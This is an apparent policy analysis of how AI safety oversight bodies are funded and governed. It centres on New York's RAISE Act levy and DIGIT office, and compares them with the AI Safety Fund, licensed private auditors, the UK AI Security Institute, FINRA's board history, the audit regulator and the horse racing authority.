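From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require the largest AI developers to pay for the state office that oversees them, without giving them a vote on how it is run. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. She had objected that the bill put broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

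The amendments copied much of California's AI safety law. However, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that the charge is in neither that law nor earlier versions of the New York bill.

### How New York charges developers

Only "large frontier developers" pay. These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but they don't pay for the office's work on those reports.

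A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The charge is therefore compulsory, since a company can avoid it only by keeping its frontier models out of the state.

The Department of Financial Services, which houses the new office, must charge these companies "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the Act, including indirect costs. The Act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. The department could divide the cost equally, by revenue or by the amount of oversight each company needs.

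The department faced the same choice with virtual-currency firms, and adopted a formula for them in 2023. According to Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know*, each firm pays an equal share of a baseline cost, plus an amount that depends on the value of its transactions and of the assets it holds for customers. The department bills firms each quarter based on estimated costs and settles the difference at the end of the year. It does not seem to have published a formula for AI developers yet.

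The figures in this example are invented. Administering the Act costs $10 million a year, split between four developers. In the last column, the department divides $4 million equally and the other $6 million in proportion to hours of oversight. The four companies account for 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% of those hours.

| Developer | Revenue ($ billions) | Equal shares ($ millions) | By revenue ($ millions) | Mixed formula ($ millions) |
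|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| B | 60 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 30 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| D | 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.6 |

The formula affects which company would gain most from keeping the office small. If revenue decides the shares, company A pays 75 cents of every extra dollar the office spends and company D pays 2.5 cents. But the total cost is only 0.0025% of the four companies' combined revenue, so they would probably care much more about the office's work than its cost.

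A company's departure also doesn't reduce the office's budget. If D withdrew its models from New York, the other three would divide the same $10 million, and an equal share would rise from $2.5 million to about $3.3 million. If a fifth developer joined instead, everyone's bill would fall, but the office would have no more to spend.

The penalties for not paying look mild for companies of this size. After a hearing, the office can impose a penalty equal to the amount owed. It can also charge $1,000 a day. The law firm Davis Polk reads this charge as covering late payment, although the Act's wording ties it to missing or false disclosure statements. A full year of that charge would be $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The ban on operating without paying is a much stronger threat, but it is unclear how the state would enforce it against unregistered companies,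 and a spokesperson declined to explain, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

### Who runs the office and sets its budget

The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), has no board. It reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints with the state Senate's consent and can dismiss at will, under the New York State Senate's *Section 202 Superintendent* (2014). The superintendent appoints the head of each unit in the department, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 205*. That presumably includes the head of DIGIT, though the RAISE Act has no provision for filling the post.

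Developers have no formal part in these appointments or in the budget. Kaitlin Asrow, then acting superintendent, told legislators that the governor's budget would establish DIGIT as a stand-alone office supported by the department (Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). The governor proposes the state's spending, and the legislature votes on it. An appropriation bill published by the New York State Senate also requires the state's budget director to approve the release of the money. The department recovers the cost from developers.

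This arrangement protects the office from the companies better than from the state's own politicians. Unlike Thomas's plan for a federal body, New York's law sets no minimum levy. A governor who wanted a weak office could propose a small budget for it, and if the legislature agreed, developers would pay less. The governor could also replace the superintendent. So developers have good reason to court the governor, who has more control over DIGIT than any single member would have over a board.

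The Act also limits the charge to the cost of administering the Act, while DIGIT's remit includes online safety in general, according to EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*. If DIGIT grew to cost $15 million and the Act accounted for 60% of that, developers would owe $9 million and the state would have to find the other $6 million elsewhere. Companies could reasonably dispute how the department divided shared costs such as rent and lawyers.

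The office would find it even harder to charge developers for research. From 2028 it must publish an annual report, which can include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and that might justify a few studies. But the Act gives the office no grant programme, and a study of harms that the Act does not cover would be difficult to describe as administration.

Much of the testing will depend on money from other sources. In November 2026 Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, where 80 researchers are to test AI systems independently (CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). The centre will also help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, gave $30 million, and the state university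 system added $25 million in research capital, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*.

If each researcher cost $200,000 a year (a figure invented for illustration), 80 researchers would cost $16 million a year, and the donors' money would run out in less than two years. The centre would then need more money from the state or from new donors. If it turned to AI companies, it would depend on voluntary contributions from the firms whose models it tests, even though DIGIT did not.

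### What influence developers keep

The office will get nearly all its information from developers. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework, so a company that promises little has fewer commitments it can be penalised for breaking. The framework must describe how the company uses national and international standards and "industry consensus best practices", so standards from the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could enter New York's system without any state official's approval.

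Every three months, a large developer must also send the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The office does not necessarily receive the assessment itself. The Act does not expressly give DIGIT the power to test a model. DIGIT can write rules that require more reporting, but writing them well requires staff who know what to ask for.

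Outsiders will find it hard to check whether the office is asking the right questions. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the annual report may describe incidents only in anonymous, aggregated form. Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed account of a security failure could help an attacker. But it also means that few outsiders could tell if DIGIT came to rely too heavily on what companies told it.

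Lobbying affected the bill before the office existed, or at least could have. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors said that technology lobbyists and investors had spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. As introduced, the bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, creating a second stream of company money for safety checks. Legislators later removed that requirement, according to MultiState. Illinois has kept a similar one in a law that also takes effect in 2027.

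Lobbying did not necessarily cause the removal. Hochul gave a different reason for her changes, and the sponsors praised the final law for going further than California's, partly because it created the office. Legislators may also have doubted that there were enough qualified auditors. Companies that want a smaller or less strict office can now argue for one each year when the state writes its budget.

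DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Theta Lake is not a frontier developer, so Gilman did not come from one of the companies that will fund DIGIT. Staff who leave DIGIT may still join one. New York's ethics law bars former state employees from appearing before their old agency for two years, but a developer can hire them for other work.

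Developers can also challenge the Act in court, and the federal government may do it for them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national AI policy. If a court struck down the whole Act, the charge would end too. A small office might also avoid writing a rule that seemed likely to prompt a lawsuit.

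The state's one safeguard against a timid office is its attorney general, who is elected separately from the governor and brings the cases for the largest penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The unit will still depend largely on DIGIT for information, because companies send their reports there.

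### Pooled grants

Developers pay voluntarily into a shared fund for safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

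At first the Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, administered the fund with advice from a committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers. After Meridian closed in 2025, the Forum, which is the companies' association, took over management. This moved the Forum closer to the choice of grants, although the donors and the stated purpose had not changed.

Pooling donations weakens the tie between a company and a researcher. A laboratory that embarrasses one donor does not lose all its support if other companies and philanthropists also contribute. But pooling does not counter interests that the companies share. For example, they might all be glad to fund work on stopping criminals from misusing a model but reluctant to fund a study of whether they should release models more slowly.

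The fund's calls for proposals have included biosecurity and cybersecurity, where the danger comes largely from people misusing models. Funding these areas suits the donors, but a careful funder with no ties to them might have done the same, because these are among the most serious risks that governments and academics have identified.

### Licensed private bodies

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers against them. To get a licence, a body would have to show technical and legal competence and independence from industry. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused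 by customers who misused their models.

The legal protection gives companies a reason to join that a purely voluntary body lacks. It also makes a certificate valuable, and developers will look for the body that grants one on the easiest terms. Suppose a licensed body gets all its income in equal fees from four clients. If it refuses to certify one of them and that client moves to a more lenient competitor, the body loses a quarter of its income. A body that passes every test of independence when it is licensed can still face this pressure a year later.

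Ball responds that the commission would periodically review the private bodies and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations. This could work, but the commission would need some technical staff of its own to tell a lenient auditor from one whose clients were safe. Competition also has an advantage, because if there were only one body and industry captured it, no rival could expose it.

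To combine pooling and licensing, developers could pay into a common fund, and the commission could assign each of them a licensed evaluator. No evaluator would then lose income by failing a client, and developers could no longer shop for a lenient evaluator. However, this would create a reason to lobby the commission over its assignments, and evaluators would have to please the commission instead of their clients.

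### A tax-funded institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is funded from general taxation, so it almost entirely avoids depending on developers for money. The government gave its predecessor, a taskforce, £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 the institute's funding was about £66 million a year. That annual sum is several times what the AI Safety Fund announced for its whole programme. Civil servants run the institute under ministers, who can redirect or cut its money without asking any developer. However, ministers have their own reasons to go easy on the industry, such as wanting AI companies to invest in Britain.

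Like the nonprofit evaluators, the institute still depends on developers for access, since it has tested models before release under voluntary agreements. It is funded by taxes, but companies have also contributed to some of its work. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud-computing business were among the backers of the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund the institute launched in 2025. Under a charge like New York's, the institute would not have depended on companies' goodwill for money, but it would still have needed that goodwill for access to their models.

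| Arrangement | Compulsory or voluntary | Who pays | Who appoints | Who decides spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's DIGIT | Compulsory | Large frontier developers, for work under the RAISE Act | The governor appoints the superintendent, who presumably appoints DIGIT's head | The governor and legislature set the budget, and the department spends it |
| AI Safety Fund | Voluntary | Four developers and philanthropic donors | The Frontier Model Forum manages the fund | The Forum, since 2025 |
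| Ball's licensed bodies | Voluntary, with legal protection for those certified | Probably developers, through fees | Each private body, subject to the commission's test of independence | Each private body |
| UK AI Security Institute | Compulsory, through general taxation | Taxpayers, with some outside money for research grants | The government | Ministers set the budget, and the institute plans its work |

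## The US brokers' regulator and the audit regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces the rules for brokerage firms in the United States. Like New York's AI office, it relies on a compulsory charge, because federal law bars most brokers from dealing with the public unless they join FINRA. Brokers elect seven of the 23 members of FINRA's board, whereas the companies that will fund the New York office have no vote on its work.

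### Who pays for FINRA and who sits on its board

Member firms pay FINRA yearly assessments based on their revenue and the number of people they register. They also pay a trading fee and charges for particular services. FINRA collects fines as well. Its board approves all major financial decisions, according to FINRA (2026). The SEC, which supervises FINRA, reviews its rules but does not approve its annual budget.

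FINRA's board has twelve public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive. According to FINRA (2024), public governors may not have a material business relationship with any broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for customers and for itself) or self-regulatory organization. As described there, the rule applies to current relationships. The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board, which writes the rules for trading in local government bonds, is stricter about past ties. People who used to work in the industry must wait five years before they can represent the public, according to FindKnowDo's *MSRB Proposes Updates to By-Laws to Reflect Recent Action on Board Governance*.

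Large firms elect three of FINRA's industry governors, small firms elect three, and mid-size firms elect one. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) reports 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones in April 2026, so each large-firm seat represented 52 firms and each small-firm seat represented 949. Counting brokers instead of firms would make the gap look smaller, because a large firm has at least 500 brokers and a small firm has at most 150.

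The board appoints the other three industry governors and all twelve public ones from names recommended by its nominating committee. If a majority of the remaining governors decide that a colleague no longer fits the category of his or her seat, that colleague must leave at once. These rules let a public majority renew itself, but they would also let an industry majority choose the public's representatives.

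The nominating committee can also nominate candidates for the elected seats. In 2026 it nominated Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James, for a large-firm seat. A rival needed signatures from only five large firms to get on the ballot. Curtis won and remains chair, so an industry governor leads a board with a majority of public governors.

The split between public and industry seats dates from 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. The by-laws that the SEC approved for the merger created this split and reserved seven seats for firms of particular sizes, according to a FINRA rule filing (SEC, 2016). The idea that outsiders should hold at least half the seats is older and came out of a scandal on the Nasdaq stock market, which NASD then owned.

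### How market makers influenced NASD's enforcement

On Nasdaq, dealers called market makers quoted a price at which they would buy each stock and a higher price at which they would sell it. The difference, or spread, was the dealer's income and the investor's cost. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but for many stocks they avoided the odd eighths, so the narrowest spread they showed was 25 cents instead of 12.5. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares at those quotes lost $250 to the spread, when it could have been $125.

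The SEC found in its report on the affair that NASD knew about this convention by 1990. At a meeting of NASD's trading committee that June, one member described the convention as an "ethic" of the market, and others warned that anyone who broke it would get telephone calls. The committee left the matter to a traders' trade association. Two years later a senior NASD executive recommended in a memo that the organisation protect dealers who narrowed their spreads from harassment by other dealers, but NASD again didn't investigate.

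Employees of market-making firms held most of the seats on Nasdaq's board and on the committees central to NASD's governance and discipline. Their position was strongest on the district committees, which had to authorise any disciplinary case staff wanted to bring, so industry members could veto a case before it began. These committees also judged contested cases and approved settlements.

NASD spent its enforcement money where market makers wanted it spent. Market makers disliked a group of small firms that used Nasdaq's automated system for small orders to trade quickly against quotes that were slow to update. NASD's New York office and its market surveillance department devoted substantial resources to policing these firms, and the NASD directory listed a telephone number for reporting them. In 1994 the small firms filed several thousand complaints that market makers were refusing to trade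 at their own quoted prices. An NASD committee dismissed most of the complaints, using criteria that conflicted with the rule it was supposed to apply.

The SEC counted the formal cases over market-rule violations that NASD brought against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange. Those firms included the larger ones in the industry.

| Type of breach | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
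|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to trade at quoted prices | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Spreads wider than allowed | 4 | 17 | 19 | 65 | 44 |
| Late or inaccurate trade reports | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

NASD brought only three cases over trade reports in 1994, although dealers reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late from February to December of that year, compared with 0.09% on the New York Stock Exchange. It brought far more cases over wide spreads, but the rule it was enforcing tied each dealer's maximum spread to the average of the three narrowest spreads in the stock. A dealer who narrowed a spread could therefore tighten the limit for everyone else, and the SEC suspected that this gave dealers a reason to stop one another from narrowing spreads.

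In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study suggesting that market makers might be colluding tacitly. NASD publicly denied this and spent money on economic research meant to discredit the finding. It sometimes ran preliminary studies to learn the likely result before hiring an outside economist, and one contract let it block publication by paying $1,000. According to an internal memo, the clause was there because of the bad publicity that "poor results" might bring.

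This is unusually good evidence of capture, because the SEC had minutes, memos and tape recordings. It nearly meets the standard Carpenter and Moss set, since the law defined NASD's duty and enforcement departed from it, partly because of the market makers' complaints. Still, NASD settled without admitting or denying most of the findings, and the SEC accepted that NASD might sincerely have regarded the small firms as a serious problem. Market makers also had influence that didn't depend on seats. Their trade associations worked closely with NASD staff on rule changes, and NASD managers asked member firms to rate individual examiners, in the name of customer service.

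### The 1996 order

In August 1996 the SEC censured NASD and ordered it to carry out 14 undertakings (SEC, 1996). The order required at least half the members of NASD's board, and of the boards of any subsidiary that did regulatory work, to be independent public or non-industry members. The same minimum applied to six committees, including those for nominations, arbitration, market surveillance and executive pay. The six did not include a finance committee.

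Other undertakings addressed industry influence that counting board seats would have missed. District committees lost their power to decide whether a case went ahead, and staff gained sole discretion over what to investigate and prosecute. Lawyers began to preside over disciplinary hearings, although industry representatives remained a majority on each panel. A new internal audit staff reported to a committee that had a public chair and a majority of public and non-industry governors. An outside consultant checked NASD's progress.

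NASD also committed to spend $100 million over five years, on top of what it had spent in 1995, on better market surveillance and more examiners, investigators and auditors. In recognition of this, the SEC did not seek a fine. NASD had more money for enforcement and more outsiders on its board after 1996 than before, but the extra spending was part of the settlement, so it cannot be credited to the outsiders.

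The timing is also evidence against board seats as the main cause of the increase in enforcement. Cases for refusing to honour quotes rose from two to thirteen in 1995, and cases over trade reports rose from three to sixteen. NASD's own board didn't get a non-industry majority until early 1996, after a committee under the former senator Warren Rudman recommended more public participation. The SEC believed that enforcement increased because NASD had learned of the SEC's concerns. In this case, the SEC's open investigation shifted resources faster than the new rule on board composition did.

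### The filing of November 2026

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones. The board's permitted size would fall from 16–25 members to 13–20, and industry would have one or two more seats than the public, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The chief executive would keep a separate seat. Industry could also hold the majority on the executive, finance, nominations and regulatory policy committees. The audit committee would keep its public majority and public chair. Governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six.

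Industry would lead by one seat or two, depending on the size of the board, and the difference is larger than it looks. The table is for a meeting that everyone attends and at which the chief executive votes.

| Board | Industry | Public | Votes for a majority | Can industry win alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, 23 members | 10 | 12 | 12 | No |
| Proposed, 13 members | 7 | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| Proposed, 14 members | 7 | 6 | 8 | No |
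| Proposed, 19 members | 10 | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Proposed, 20 members | 10 | 9 | 11 | No |

Industry members could pass anything they agreed on if the board had an odd number of members, but with an even number they would have exactly half the votes and would need one more, from either the chief executive, whom the board hires, or a public governor.

The present public majority is just as thin. Suppose the governors are voting on an enforcement budget, every public governor wants a larger one than any industry governor, and the chief executive's preference lies in between. On today's board, the median member is the public governor closest to industry's view. On a board of 13, it would be the industry governor closest to the public's view. Moving to a board of 13 could therefore cut the budget a lot if the two groups are far apart, but will barely change it if those two governors think much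 alike.

The effect on appointments could last longer, because an industry majority on both the board and its nominating committee would choose the public governors and decide whether to reappoint them. Terms last three years, so a public governor who wanted to serve the nine-year maximum would need that majority to reappoint them twice.

FINRA mainly argues that the reason for the 1996 rule no longer exists. In a fact sheet published with the filing, it points out that NASD's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 ended certain conflicts between running a market and policing it. FINRA also cites protections that do not depend on who sits on the board, including SEC oversight, internal audit, professional staff who control enforcement decisions, and adjudicators who are independent of the member firms. It expects a smaller board with an industry majority to work more efficiently, include a wider range of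 firms and make better use of their expertise.

The sale of Nasdaq addressed part of the problem the SEC found in 1996. NASD had worried about losing listings to the New York Stock Exchange when it should have been investigating its dealers, and FINRA has no listings to lose. But the sale didn't address the market makers' influence, which came from their seats on the committees rather than from NASD's ownership of the market. Brokers still have an interest in which rules FINRA enforces hardest and which kinds of firm it examines most.

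FINRA's point about staff control is stronger, since the district committees' veto over cases was probably the worst feature of the old system. But the 1996 order put staff discretion under the board's supervision. A board that cannot stop a particular investigation can still decide how many investigators to employ, or buy better software for registering brokers instead of for detecting fraud. The finance committee would be one of the committees that industry could control.

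Supporters of the change can also point out that Congress never required a public majority at FINRA. The Securities Exchange Act requires only fair representation of members and at least one director who represents investors and companies that issue securities. Congress did require a public majority for the municipal bond board, in a 2010 law. FINRA's majority is therefore required only by its own by-laws and the 1996 undertaking, and the SEC can release FINRA from both.

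FINRA is applying separately for relief from the undertaking on board and committee seats. The SEC published the by-law filing on 10 November and took comments until 4 December. In late November, the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page listed some comments but no decision. The law gives the SEC 45 days from publication in the Federal Register to approve the change, reject it or open longer proceedings, and the SEC can extend this to 90 days.

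### What the public majority has achieved

If public governors had been a strong check on the industry, FINRA under their majority would probably have made some decisions that brokers disliked and could have blocked. It has made a few. In 2021, for example, it adopted a rule that lets it require firms with unusually bad disciplinary records to set money aside in a restricted account. But that was fourteen years after the merger, and many well-run brokerages had no reason to oppose a rule aimed at their worst competitors.

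FINRA's treatment of brokers who break the rules remains a weak point. *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System*, in The Daily Upside, cites research by the asset manager Alpha Architect, which found that about 30% of brokers sanctioned by FINRA are still active in the industry within two years. Firms that hire them have a 25% higher rate of later misconduct than their peers. These figures suggest that monitoring such firms would be a good use of money. They do not show that FINRA punishes too lightly, since some sanctions are for small offences and suspensions are temporary.

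With the public majority in place, FINRA filed 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, according to an analysis by the law firm CSG Law reported in The Daily Upside. Actions against small firms, however, rose by 27% to 103. That is an increase of about 22, so actions against everyone else must have fallen by roughly 149. Small firms have long complained that FINRA treats them more harshly than large ones, and the pattern resembles that of the early 1990s. But the number of cases doesn't measure how serious they were, and large firms can afford lawyers who settle a matter before it becomes a formal action.

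FINRA has since commissioned an outside review of its enforcement by Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, and the law professor Paul Eckert. Several of their 24 recommendations would give firms more protection, according to National Law Review's *FINRA Enforcement Review Calls for Major Reforms*. One would let a firm ask a neutral decision-maker to narrow a burdensome demand for documents. This might well be fairer, but it would also take staff time, so the same budget would pay for fewer investigations unless the other proposals, such as fewer duplicate requests, saved as much time.

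Lawyers who represent investors see FINRA turning toward the industry. FINRA is considering changes to its arbitration system, in which customers bring claims against brokers. Michael Bixby, the president of the lawyers' association, PIABA, said the changes would grant "the industry's wish list" (Waddell, 2026, *FINRA Seeks to Revamp Controversial Arbitration Rules*). The lawyers have a stake in this, since larger awards mean larger fees. A defence lawyer told Waddell that FINRA's questions covered complaints that one or both sides had been making for years.

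The clearest dispute over spending concerns $150 million that FINRA planned to return to its members. PIABA's *FINRA One Pager* (2026) asks Congress to make FINRA put the money into a fund for investors who won arbitration awards that brokers never paid. The refund would average about $50,000 for each of roughly 3,000 firms. FINRA could answer that fees it did not need belong to the firms that paid them, and that careful firms should not have to cover the debts of bankrupt ones. Still, unpaid awards directly harm investors, whose interests public governors are supposed to consider. A board with a public majority was responsible for the refund, so it is hard to argue that the majority reliably directs money toward the public.

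Rules on particular funds may have had more effect. FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts what they can pay for. If fines went into the general budget, a year of heavy penalties would let the board cut every member's fees, and staff would have a reason to seek large fines whenever money was short. The board still allocates the previous year's fines each spring, but it publishes a report on their use. An industry majority on the board would inherit these restrictions but might be able to loosen them, because they rest partly on FINRA's own financial principles.

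Board members' careers may help explain why the public majority has not led to sharper conflict. The four new governors FINRA announced under Curtis's chairmanship were a former chairman of the federal agency that regulates futures trading, a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler, the chief legal officer of the online broker Robinhood and the general counsel of the Texas teachers' pension fund. The pension fund's lawyer had worked for the SEC and chaired FINRA's appeals council. The Robinhood executive, plainly an industry governor, had once been an SEC commissioner.

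All four know finance well, and a pension fund is a large investor with good reason to want honest brokers. But public and industry governors who come from the same few regulators, law firms and banks are likely to share assumptions about what FINRA is for. None of the four biographies describes a career spent representing small investors. Four people are too few to generalise from. A proper study would have to follow the votes and later jobs of many governors, but FINRA's summaries of board meetings do not show how each member voted.

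The record gives some support to both sides of the argument over the filing. If public governors have seldom resisted the industry, removing their majority may change little. But they may have blocked proposals that never became public, in which case the harm will become visible only after the change.

### How the SEC's control has grown

Seats on FINRA's board also matter less than they once did because the SEC now decides more. Kevin Frazier traces this change in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In the 1930s Congress left exchanges and dealers to govern themselves, with the SEC ready to step in. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC at the time, compared its power to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. In 1975, after self-regulation had repeatedly fallen short, Congress gave the SEC power over many more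 of the industry's rules and disciplinary decisions. The SEC has also used informal pressure.

Frazier accepts that some of this was justified, since expulsion from FINRA can put a firm out of business and the courts want the government to supervise such decisions. But each new approval or appeal slows the private body down, and speed was one of the reasons for having it. Frazier attributes the federal control to FINRA's range of jobs. It writes rules and inspects, investigates, judges and punishes firms, and a private body with that much power attracts government oversight.

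Frazier would therefore give private bodies narrower tasks. Research, testing, auditing and the drafting of technical standards could go to several specialised bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. The government would still decide whether to compel disclosure, fine a company or shut it out of a market. A captured board would then do less harm, because a body that only tests products cannot protect its members from punishment. But capture might become more likely, because each small board would need its own independent members and each body would draw its money and experts from fewer companies. Frazier admits that companies might also seek out the most lenient forum.

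One of the 1996 undertakings required NASD to build an audit trail that could reconstruct who had traded what and when. Its successor, the Consolidated Audit Trail, belongs jointly to FINRA and the stock exchanges, 29 organisations in total, and its running costs rose to nearly $250 million a year. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that on 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the system and to pay its own costs of running it with money from Congress. The SEC said the system was hard to administer because so many owners governed it. If the plan goes ahead, the self-regulators' boards will no longer control one of the industry's largest surveillance costs, which will depend instead on what Congress appropriates.

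The SEC can reject a FINRA rule that favours brokers, but it doesn't approve FINRA's budget, so it has no similar chance to block a decision to hire fewer examiners. The case for public governors is strongest on spending decisions like this.

### The audit regulator

Congress took a different approach to accountants. Until 2002 the profession largely regulated itself, through reviews in which one audit firm checked another. A Public Oversight Board, made up mostly of distinguished outsiders, oversaw the reviews, but the profession's trade association funded the board. In 2000 the board planned special reviews of whether the big firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients, and the association's section for audit firms refused to pay for them. The profession could therefore limit what the board examined by withholding money, even though outsiders held most of the seats.

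After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It inspects the firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards and punishes violations. Exactly two of its five members must be, or have been, certified accountants. If one of those two is the chair, they must not have practised in the five years before their appointment. Members work full time and may not hold another job. They may not receive money from an audit firm, apart from fixed payments such as a pension.

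| | FINRA now | FINRA as proposed | Audit regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main payers | Brokerage firms | Brokerage firms | Listed companies |
| Board | 12 public, 10 industry, chief executive | Industry ahead by one or two, chief executive | Five members, two of them accountants |
| Who chooses it | Firms elect seven, and the board appoints the rest | Firms and an industry-majority board | The SEC |
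| Who approves the budget | The board | The board | The board, then the SEC |

The audit regulator's money comes mainly from listed companies, in proportion to their market value, and since 2010 also from broker-dealers. Audit firms pay only registration and annual fees, which cover the cost of handling their paperwork, so no firm can gain influence by threatening to withhold its fees. The companies that fund the regulator are the auditors' clients, and some might prefer an undemanding audit. But there are thousands of them, the charge is compulsory, and their shareholders, who bear the cost, benefit if auditors catch false accounts.

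These rules did not prevent a serious breach by staff. Between 2015 and 2017 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the regulator was about to inspect. KPMG had been doing badly in inspections and had hired people from the regulator. One of them brought confidential information along, and former colleagues, one of whom was hoping for a job at KPMG, later passed on more. The lists let partners recheck the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019, in a settlement that also covered cheating on training exams.

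The composition rule could not have prevented the leak, because it applies only to the five board members and the leak came from inspection staff. An inspector's most valuable future employer is usually one of the firms they inspect. A long cooling-off period for staff would have helped, but it would also have made inspectors harder to recruit. The leak also wasted part of the inspection budget, because the regulator learned little about KPMG's ordinary work from inspecting audits the firm had already repaired.

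The board gained distance from accountants but became dependent on the SEC, which appoints its members, approves its budget and, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, can remove members at will. The SEC replaced all five members in 2017 and most of the board again in 2021. The board that followed imposed record penalties. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the regulator and hand its work to the SEC, but the provision was dropped from the bill in the Senate. The SEC's new leadership then pushed out the chair.

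For 2026 the SEC approved a budget of about $362 million for the audit regulator, about 9% less than the year before, and cut the chair's salary by roughly half. In January 2026 it named a new chair, the former Ernst & Young partner Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members. None of these changes needed an audit firm's consent or altered the limit of two accountants on the board. The pay cut may still affect who is willing to serve. The post is full-time and rules out other earnings, so it is easier to accept for someone with a comfortable pension, and the law expressly lets retired audit partners keep theirs.

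## Safety bodies in horse racing, electricity and nuclear power

The audit regulator reserves two of its five seats for accountants, but three other American safety bodies funded by industry have very different boards. People from the industry hold four of the nine seats at the horse racing authority and none at the body that sets reliability rules for the electric grid. Utility executives fill the board of the institute that inspects nuclear plants. The nuclear institute still has the best reputation for strictness of the three, which suggests that the number of industry seats doesn't decide how strict a safety body is.

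### The racing authority's board

In 2019 more than 400 Thoroughbreds died in the United States from racing-related injuries, a much higher rate than in Europe or Asia, according to SCOTUSblog. Each state regulated its own racing until 2020, when Congress recognised a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA), as the national rule-maker on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, supervises HISA.

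*Recognition of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority*, the section of the U.S. Code that sets up the board, requires five directors from outside the equine industry, one of whom must be the chair. The other four represent different parts of the industry, with no more than one from each. The law bars from the board anyone who has a financial interest in racehorses or provides goods or services to them, as well as officers of industry associations. It also bars the employees, business partners and close relatives of all these people.

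Unusually, the bar covers all nine directors, so the four who represent the industry can have no current stake in it. The first four included a retired president of the Keeneland racecourse in Kentucky and a professor of veterinary medicine. Such people know the industry and may sympathize with it, but their income doesn't depend on the outcome of a vote.

Past ties are allowed. Leonard Coleman, one of the two leaders of the first nominating committee, was a former director of Churchill Downs, the company that owns the Kentucky Derby, according to American Farriers Journal's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority Appoints Board, Committee Members*. The connection doesn't seem to have made the company an ally of HISA. Churchill Downs later sued over HISA's fees, and in September 2026 it asked the FTC to review HISA's governance and transparency, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *Churchill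 Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator*.

The nominating committee has seven independent members from business, sport and academia. It chose the first board from more than 160 nominations. Since then it has only recommended candidates for board vacancies, and the board fills vacancies on the committee. An independent majority on the board can therefore renew itself, much as FINRA's public majority can.

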